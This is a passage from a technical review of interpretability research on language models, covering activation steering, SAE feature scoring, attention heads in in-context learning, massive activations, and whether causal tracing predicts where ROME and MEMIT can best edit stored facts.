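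The best layer to steer also depends on the concept. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched the output language of two small models by steering each layer along the principal component that best separated sentences in two languages. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese produced text that was 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for random directions of the same size. So a direction that separates two languages well can also be effective for steering. The useful layers were 17 to 23 for English to Chinese, 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 for English to Spanish, and 12 to 17 for Spanish to English. The last layer responded even to weak steering, but its output tended to collapse into repetition. Language affects the choice of nearly every word, which may be why steering at the last layer can change a text's language but not its mood.

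Srivastav found that different layers mattered when he removed the language direction instead of adding to it. With Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters the model wrote were still Chinese after he removed the direction at an early or middle layer, but only 18% were after he removed it at the last layer. Self-repair could explain the difference, since there are no later layers to restore the signal after the last one.

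### Features that detect a concept and features that promote it

Researchers usually work out what an SAE feature represents from the texts on which it is most active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that these texts are a poor guide to the effect of amplifying the feature. They gave each feature two scores, both based on a list $\ell$ of 20 tokens. To make this list, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

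The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same tokens that it favours. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce those tokens. Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then took whichever token in $\ell$ the model ranked highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

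$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

A score near 1 means that amplification makes the model almost certain to produce a token from the list.

One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate amplification had no useful effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 that favoured the word "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

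The difference makes sense because the model predicts the next token. A feature that activates on "primary" can help later layers predict "school" without making "primary" more likely. A feature that promotes "hair" has to be active before the word appears, so it will usually activate on other words.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One that did was most strongly associated with "contact", and amplifying it made the model write "lenses".

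They then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. On average, texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding features at random made no difference. This result is partly to be expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list.

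AxBench is a better test, grading whether a steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a gain of 21%. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered grades with the lower ones that the AxBench paper reported for SAE steering, not with their own unfiltered runs. Filtering also drops any concept whose feature has a low score, so the method is better at identifying features to avoid than at finding a way to steer a particular concept. Prompting the model scored about 1.07, roughly double the best SAE result.

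The output score also depends on a single prompt, and a feature's effect can vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more regular effects than features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as one would expect, because the word to copy is different in every prompt. This also suggests that a low output score doesn't rule out an important effect, since the prompt "In my experience," contains nothing for a copying feature to copy.

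### What a correlation predicts about an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how badly a correlation can mislead. They gave four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, prompts such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For each SAE feature, they fitted a regression across prompts to predict the log-probability of the right answer from the feature's score at the last token. If the relationship were causal, the slope would also predict how much steering along the feature changes the answer.

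They took up to ten features with the steepest slopes for each task and steered each one by a small amount. The actual effect was typically between 0.25% and 0.76% of the predicted one, depending on the model, so the regression's predictions were roughly 130 to 400 times too large.

In the toy network, component $b$ always equals $a$, so regressing the output on $b$ gives a slope of 3, even though changing $b$ does not affect the output.

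Guo and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $F(x)$ be the output for activation $x$, let $\zeta$ be a direction along which the observed activations never vary, and let $x_0$ be one of those activations. Now define a second function:

$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0)$$

For every observed activation, the added term is zero, so the two functions give the same outputs, but they respond differently to steering along $\zeta$. No statistic computed only from the observed activations and outputs can be used to determine which function describes the model. In the experiments, almost all of a typical steering vector's length lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

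Researchers with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient, which also covers directions along which the observed activations never vary. The estimated effect of adding $\Delta$ to the activation is the average of $\Delta^\top \nabla F$ over prompts. This estimate matched the small steering effects almost exactly, as it must for small enough steps. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was still more accurate than the regression for almost every feature. At five times that size, most of the gradient estimates were badly wrong.

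Guo and colleagues also tested how well the gradient and the regression predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability. The gradient was correct in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression seems worse than guessing because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The regression used only the last token, where many features were never active, so it often predicted no change for features that had an effect through earlier tokens.

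Gradients were also better for choosing features. In 16 of 28 comparisons, the feature with the largest gradient-estimated effect also had the largest steering effect at the scale of its highest activation. The regression slope picked the right feature once. Sets of features that Guo and colleagues chose by gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets they chose by correlation or slope. The best observational method, FDFI, which accounts for dependence between features, chose sets with larger effects than the gradient did in Gemma-2-2B, but not in the other three models. Observational scores can therefore find useful features even when they don't predict how large those features' effects will be.

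### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model may answer "small". Researchers have credited this ability, called in-context learning, to two kinds of attention head.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Marie" again, the head attends to "Curie" and makes that token more likely. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that in models with two or three layers and no MLPs, induction heads formed during training at the same time as the models became better at using long contexts. Removing the heads made the models worse at using them.

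A function-vector head carries information about the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Other researchers later found that they could get the model to perform the task by adding up the outputs of such heads and inserting the total into a run without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Their induction score describes where a head attends. To compute it, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly the head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first.

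Their function-vector score is a patching effect. They shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task, $\bar a$. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for the right answer, the score is

$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

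Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, because the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

The relationship between induction heads and function-vector heads affected the ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt set heads to their average output and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. They then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did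 about as much harm as removing random heads. When they left the top induction heads in place instead, removing function-vector heads still did considerable harm.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Their test somewhat favours these heads because the function-vector score already measures a causal effect on similar tasks, although they used different tasks for scoring and testing. Excluding the overlapping heads also counts any head that does both jobs as a function-vector head. The experiment still shows that attending in the induction pattern isn't enough to make a head important for these tasks.

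Olsson and colleagues had also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

Ablating a fully trained model also can't show what it needed during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise around the time induction heads appeared, and many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads may start out as induction heads.

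Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads by adding snippets to the training text in which 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation at each size with or without snippets. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them, but performance on standard benchmarks barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had stronger early induction heads than the models trained with snippets, and it did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word.

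They then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks, compared with removing the same number of random heads.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With snippets: induction heads | With snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
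| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more on their induction heads, but the random controls make this less clear. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between the effects of removing induction heads and removing random ones was 10.4 points with ordinary text and 14.1 points with snippets. In the smallest model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. They also chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the harm may have come from heads that also carry function vectors.

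### Choosing attention heads to steer

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared heads that encode a property with heads that have a large predicted effect on the output. They asked three models to answer maths problems without showing any working. For each head, they subtracted the average activation at the end of prompts the model answered wrongly from the average for prompts it answered correctly. Most heads contained some information about whether the answer would be right.

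To decide which heads to steer, they looked at how the replies began. Correct replies often started with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of first tokens in correct and incorrect replies, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. If steering a head by one standard deviation adds $\delta$ to the residual stream, the head's score is

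$$s = \big\langle W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\ \delta \big\rangle$$

A high score means steering the head should favour the openings of correct replies. The score is a prediction made from the model's weights and does not account for changes that later layers might make to $\delta$. COMPASS steers the eight highest-scoring heads in a group of late layers.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 is harder.

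| Model | Problems | No steering | Steering the 8 heads that best decode correctness | Steering the 8 COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

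These figures all come from steering. They show where steering improves the model's answers, but not which heads the model relies on without it.

The comparison between the two sets of heads is also uneven. The best-decoding heads were selected from the whole model with a method first developed to steer truthfulness, while the COMPASS heads came only from late layers that had worked well on a separate set of problems. The steering strengths started at eight standard deviations. A weak enough intervention would have left accuracy almost unchanged, so the fall from 42.4% to 23.6% means that even the best strength tested was too strong for the best-decoding heads.

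Dutta and colleagues ran a fairer test with Llama on MATH-500. Steering the COMPASS heads gave 45.0% accuracy, while steering random heads from the same layers, with the same strength and their own correctness directions, gave 41.1%. The difference is about 20 problems out of 500. Steering the COMPASS heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. The unsteered model scored 40.8% in this test but 42.4% in the main results, and that gap is more than a third as large as the gain from steering.

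The effect on GSM8K was much larger. Steering a single head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction at all eight heads lowered it to 46.8%. But these heads may control whether the model shows its working, rather than do the reasoning themselves. In Dutta and colleagues' examples, the steered models open with "To" and then write out a short solution, despite the instruction to answer directly. Llama's 83.7% with steering is also almost the same as its 83.4% when asked to reason step by step. Forcing unsteered replies to begin with "To" would help test this explanation.

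The search for the best group of layers in Llama selected only the last layer, where Wang and colleagues found no effect on joy in Qwen. Steering at that layer can affect little besides the choice of the next token. For a maths problem, though, the first token of the reply can determine whether the model works through the problem or guesses.

### Components that carry no information but are needed

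Activity can also make a component look less important than it is. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are the clearest example. Setting them to zero ruins the model, but setting them to their averages does no harm. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations. Zeroing both lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 71.9% to 37.5%, while replacing them with their averages left it at 71.9%.

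Over 100 texts, the larger of the two averaged −1,278, with a standard deviation of about 15. Because the value varies by only about 1%, a probe can extract little information about the text from it. A search for components whose activity differs between two kinds of input would probably miss it too.

Massive activations influence the model through attention. An attention head's weights over tokens must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Once massive activations appear, heads in later layers give most of their attention to the few tokens that carry them. These tokens, known as attention sinks, add a nearly constant term to the heads' output. Zeroing the massive activations at an early layer therefore disrupts attention in later layers.

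A model can also learn to do without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constant terms in their attention layers, the models didn't develop them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (by a different Sun and colleagues) reports that changing how a model normalizes its activations can suppress the massive ones while leaving the attention sinks in place, and that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better performance in several models from a method that acts on the token carrying the massive activations. The collapse after zeroing these activations shows how much LLaMA2 relies on them as trained, but it doesn't show that a language model needs them.

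## Where a fact is traced and where it can be edited

The best-known conflict between two interventions is between causal tracing and weight editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. This undercuts the natural assumption that a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, should be edited at the layer where tracing finds it.

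### Causal tracing step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and the experimenter saves its activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
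2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. The later layers then run normally.

If $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation ("is in the city of"), $o$ the correct answer and $v_{t,\ell}$ the saved activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, then

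$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Dividing this by the probability lost to the noise gives a fraction that is comparable between facts. Suppose, to invent a value, that restoring one activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462. The fractional effect is then

$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5$$

so this activation brings back half of what the noise removed.

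Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. A single MLP contributes little, so experimenters usually restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time, so their effect "at layer 6" is the combined effect of restoring layers 4 to 8.

Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found large effects for MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these MLPs store facts, and they designed an editing method based on that conclusion.

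### Writing a new fact into the weights

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats part of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. An MLP first expands the vector at each position into a longer vector $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$ to produce its output. ROME takes $k$ as the key, which identifies the subject, and $Wk$ as the value, which carries facts about the subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor first runs the prompt and reads the key $k_*$ at the last token of "Space Needle". The next step is to find an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that position. The editor finds it by gradient descent, adjusting the output repeatedly to make "Paris" more likely. Finally, the editor adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $k_*$ maps to $v_*$. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which presents a tool for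 exploring edits, give the formula:

$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer computes on ordinary text. When $\Delta$ multiplies $k_*$, the fraction becomes 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the edit moves the output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the key's overlap with $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were $(1, 0)$, the output for $(0, 1)$ would not change, and the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ would move 60% as far as the output for $k_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that ordinary keys use heavily, which protects the model's other facts.

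MEMIT, which the same group introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and scales to about 100 times as many edits as other methods. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the derivation. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys for the new facts and the columns of $V_1$ the values they should map to. The update to one layer is

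$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones. This update balances the new facts against the old ones, so even a single new key stops a little short of its target value, whereas ROME would reach it exactly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. It calculates the total change needed at the highest of these layers, then edits them in order from lowest to highest. With four layers, the first supplies a quarter of the change, the second a third of what remains, the third half of the rest, and the fourth whatever is left. MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining change after each step because editing one layer alters the input to the next.

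Both methods edit layers chosen from average tracing results. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default. Meng and colleagues checked the choice by editing at many layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, edits carried over best to paraphrases at layer 18, near the peak of the tracing effect. They took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. But they compared averages, which don't show whether a particular fact that traces to layer 20 is best edited there.

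### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues compared where individual facts are traced with where they can be edited. They used 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one for editing. For many of these facts, tracing effects were strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

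They used ROME to write the false answer at each of nine layers in turn, starting from the original model each time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the largest tracing effect at any token. The correlation at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were very slightly harder to rewrite at that layer. They should have been easier to rewrite if the best place to edit a fact were the place where tracing locates it. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

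They then pooled the layers and fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. A regression's $R^2$ is the share of the variation it explains.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Someone who already knows which layer the editor chose gains almost nothing from the tracing result.

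Tracing is itself an intervention, so its disagreement with editing is not a case of a correlational method failing a causal test. Tracing measures whether one activation, computed from the real subject, is enough to restore the true answer when the rest of the model receives noise. Editing measures whether a change to the weights is enough to produce a false answer when the subject is intact. Both results are causal, and they can differ without either being wrong. In the toy network, copying $c$ between runs changed nothing, yet reversing its sign flipped every answer. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that their result does not invalidate tracing as a way to find where activations carry a fact. The result does count against using tracing to choose where to edit.

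### Making the edit more like the trace

If the two methods disagree because they measure different things, the disagreement should shrink as the editing task becomes more like tracing. Hase and colleagues tested this with four variants of the task. They tried each variant with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with fine-tuning that limited how far any weight could move, applied to either one layer or five. The table gives the lowest and highest $R^2$ among the four methods when the regression used only the edit layer, and the largest increase in $R^2$ from adding the tracing results with any method.

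| Editing task | Goal | $R^2$ from edit layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
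| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely even though the subject is noise | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

Tracing helped least in fact erasure and error injection. Knowing a fact's location might seem most useful for erasure, but erasure here means only lowering an answer's probability on a prompt, a much weaker goal than removing the knowledge for good.

Fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and target as tracing, gave the strongest relationship, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. That can't be the full explanation, because ROME and MEMIT received the same noisy input, and for them tracing added only 0.3 and 0.9 points.

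One difference between tracing and editing still remains in fact forcing. Tracing restores an activation that the model computed from the words "The Space Needle". Editing can use any weights that produce "Seattle", including weights that work nothing like the model's normal recall of the fact.

### How much variation was there to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. When nearly every edit succeeds, success varies too little for tracing or any other measure to predict it.

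The edit layer's $R^2$ of 0.947 must therefore come almost entirely from the last layer. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average score there was close to zero. The reason doesn't depend on where the model stores facts. ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject, but the model predicts its answer at the end of the prompt. A change made in the last layer can't reach that position because no attention heads remain to carry it. The contrast between 0.947 and 0.016 mostly reflects the failure of these last-layer edits, so it is less impressive than it looks.

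The other tests avoid this problem to varying degrees. Switching to another editing method lowers the $R^2$ from the edit layer, to as little as 0.067 for single-layer fine-tuning on tracing reversal. But a low $R^2$ doesn't prove that there was much variation for tracing to explain, since the scores might have hardly varied. A fairer measure is the share of the variation left unexplained by the edit layer that tracing can explain. That share is about 2% for error injection with ROME and about 9% for fact forcing with fine-tuning, the best case.

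The most useful check averages the rewrite score with the paraphrase score, which measures whether the edit carries over to prompts with different wording, and the neighbourhood score, which measures whether similar subjects keep their old answers. For ROME, the edit layer alone predicted this average with a typical error of 0.13, so edits at the same layer turned out differently for different facts. Adding the tracing results raised the $R^2$ only from 0.620 to 0.629. At most layers, the relationship between tracing and edit success was slightly negative, whereas using tracing to choose where to edit would require a positive one. For the paraphrase score alone, adding tracing raised the $R^2$ from 0.279 to 0.303, leaving about 70% of the variation unexplained.

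Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis in these settings:

- On ZSRE, a dataset of questions rather than sentences to complete, the edit layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.795 and tracing alone gave 0.042.
- In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 percentage points, again on fact forcing.
- When they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them, the correlations with edit success were again near zero.
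- When they used the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, no layer showed a positive correlation.

A further check addressed the possibility that every layer holds part of each fact, so that any edit would land somewhere the model stores it. The check looked at the 74 of 652 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated, with no more than three layers besides the peak reaching half the peak effect. Tracing was no more useful for these facts, raising the $R^2$ from 0.927 to 0.929.

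The near-perfect rewrite scores therefore weaken the main comparison but don't overturn the result. If ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer, an editor doesn't need to find the layer where tracing locates the fact. The evidence is also limited to two models of at most 6 billion parameters and to short English prompts about simple relations.

The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Changing an island's location can make a model describe the island as a university campus. To measure this damage, Hase and colleagues had the original model describe each subject, then checked how well the edited model predicted those descriptions. Edits to later layers generally scored better on this measure, although edits to earlier layers scored better on most of the others.

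### Many layers could store a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact because it overrides the stored fact rather than replacing it. Information about the subject builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer might outweigh what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

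ROME's second step makes this plausible because it uses gradient descent to search for a value that produces the new answer after all the later layers have run. If some of those layers would add evidence for "Seattle", the search can find a value strong enough to counteract them, without identifying which layers they are.

Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with their own explanation but do not resolve it. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, because each layer depends on getting the right information from earlier layers. So it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream.

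Benz and colleagues followed GPT-2 XL's processing of "Elon Musk was born in" by converting the residual stream at each layer into next-token scores. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa was the token "Cape", which entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. They infer that the model processes the new fact differently from the old one. If an edit pushes the answer directly into the residual stream, later layers may not need to look anything up, and the edit could then work from many different layers.

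The same example illustrates the main dispute. Tracing would have pointed to layer 7 for this prompt, not layer 17, and editing at layer 7 gave similar results.

This is only one example, and edited answers don't always appear so soon. When Benz and colleagues edited layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would name Berlin as the capital of Madagascar, "Berlin" didn't reach first place until layer 23. They don't report when the original answer emerged in that model, so it is hard to say whether layer 23 is early or late. The override explanation fits what researchers have seen, but testing it properly would require comparing how old and new answers develop for many facts.

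### Rewording the prompt moves the traced layer

The comparison so far assumes that each fact has a traced layer. Benz and colleagues tested this informally by rewording prompts for GPT-2 XL and recording the layer with the strongest tracing result.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
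| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |

Tracing located most rewordings of a fact in the same broad region of the model, but a single-layer edit requires a more precise choice. For the same fact about the Eiffel Tower, tracing different rewordings would lead to three different choices of layer for ROME to edit.

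A prompt's wording can also supply part of the answer. In both prompts with "downtown", "Seattle" was among the ten most likely tokens by layer 3, long before the traced layer. When Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence and added "district", "Seattle" no longer appeared that early. They think the model was matching "downtown" with "Seattle" rather than recalling anything about the Space Needle.

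Benz and colleagues tried only a few prompts and say that the pattern needs a systematic study. The pattern can't explain the result from Hase and colleagues, because they used the same prompt for tracing and for calculating the rewrite score. But it may help explain why tracing was a poor guide to the paraphrase score, since a trace on one wording might not apply to another.

### When the averages agree

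The evidence against tracing is strongest for individual facts. Average results can look quite different, as Park and Jo found in masked diffusion models. These language models start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo studied two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary models of similar size. In all four, tracing results peaked where Meng and colleagues had found a peak, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

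They then used MEMIT to edit each diffusion model four layers at a time, moving the window up through the model, and measured how often the edits produced the new answer. The rank correlation between the tracing effect and editing success across windows was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

The figure for LLaDA compares layers rather than facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. For example, two facts might have tracing effects of 0.6 and 0.4 at layer 5, and of 0.2 and 0.1 at layer 20, while edits to either fact succeed 90% of the time at layer 5 and 50% of the time at layer 20. The average tracing effect and average edit success would both be lower at layer 20, but knowing which fact has the larger tracing effect wouldn't help predict which edit will work. Park and Jo couldn't have tested whether tracing effects predict edit success for individual facts, because they used one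 dataset for tracing and another for editing.

The low correlation in Dream has a familiar cause. Tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while editing kept working over a much wider range of layers. Poor measurement of the tracing effect probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because two other ways of locating the fact, one based on gradients and one on zeroing MLP outputs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing. Three methods can therefore agree closely on where a model recalls facts and still be a poor guide to where editing works.

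Tracing can also point to the wrong token. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect peaked at the first token of the subject. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

Even at the best location, an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to location. In LLaDA, success fell from 92% when the new answer was one token long to 27% when it was four, while in LLaMA-3-8B, a comparable autoregressive model, it fell only from 98% to 89%. Park and Jo traced the problem to having optimised the edit only for the case where every token of the answer was still blank. When they also optimised it for partly completed answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%, although they edited the same layers.

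### Choosing a layer without tracing

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much an editor loses by using one layer for all facts, which matters if tracing can't pick the best layer for each fact. In three models and on five datasets, they edited every fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They then compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a golden layer.

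Editing every fact at the same layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, editing at the golden layer got 98.7% of the new answers' tokens right, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. The gap was larger than 6 percentage points only on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where it reached 7.6 points in Gemma3-12B. Even a perfect method of locating individual facts would therefore rarely improve rewriting by much over a well-chosen fixed layer.

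The best fixed layer for rewriting was between 15 and 19 in GPT-2 XL, depending on the dataset, close to the layer 18 that Meng and colleagues had favoured. In LLaMA2-7B it ranged from 4 to 19, mostly because many layers did almost equally well, as one would expect if many layers could store a fact.

To find a good layer without editing at all of them, Datta and colleagues use gradients. For a small sample of facts, let $g_L$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the old answer with respect to the weights of layer $L$, and let $g'_L$ be the same gradient for the new answer. They choose the layer with the highest total score

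$$\sum_{\text{facts}} g_L^\top g'_L$$

after excluding layers with extreme values. Their justification starts from the size of the edit. To reduce the loss on the new answer by a small amount $\delta$, the smallest sufficient change to the layer has length $\delta / \lVert g'_L \rVert$. A high score requires a large $g'_L$ relative to $g_L$'s size, so it guarantees that a fairly small change will do.

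This argument doesn't explain why the old answer's gradient should matter, since $\lVert g'_L \rVert$ alone gives the size of the smallest change. Datta and colleagues tried that simpler score on WikiBio. Its results were identical to the full score's in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, but including the old answer's gradient helped in GPT-2 XL, where rewriting accuracy was 74.8% with the full score and 40.6% with the simpler one.

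They also compared their chosen layer with the layer that average tracing recommends and with the mean result from three random layers. These are the results on ZSRE. Locality is the percentage of tokens that stayed the same in answers to unrelated questions.

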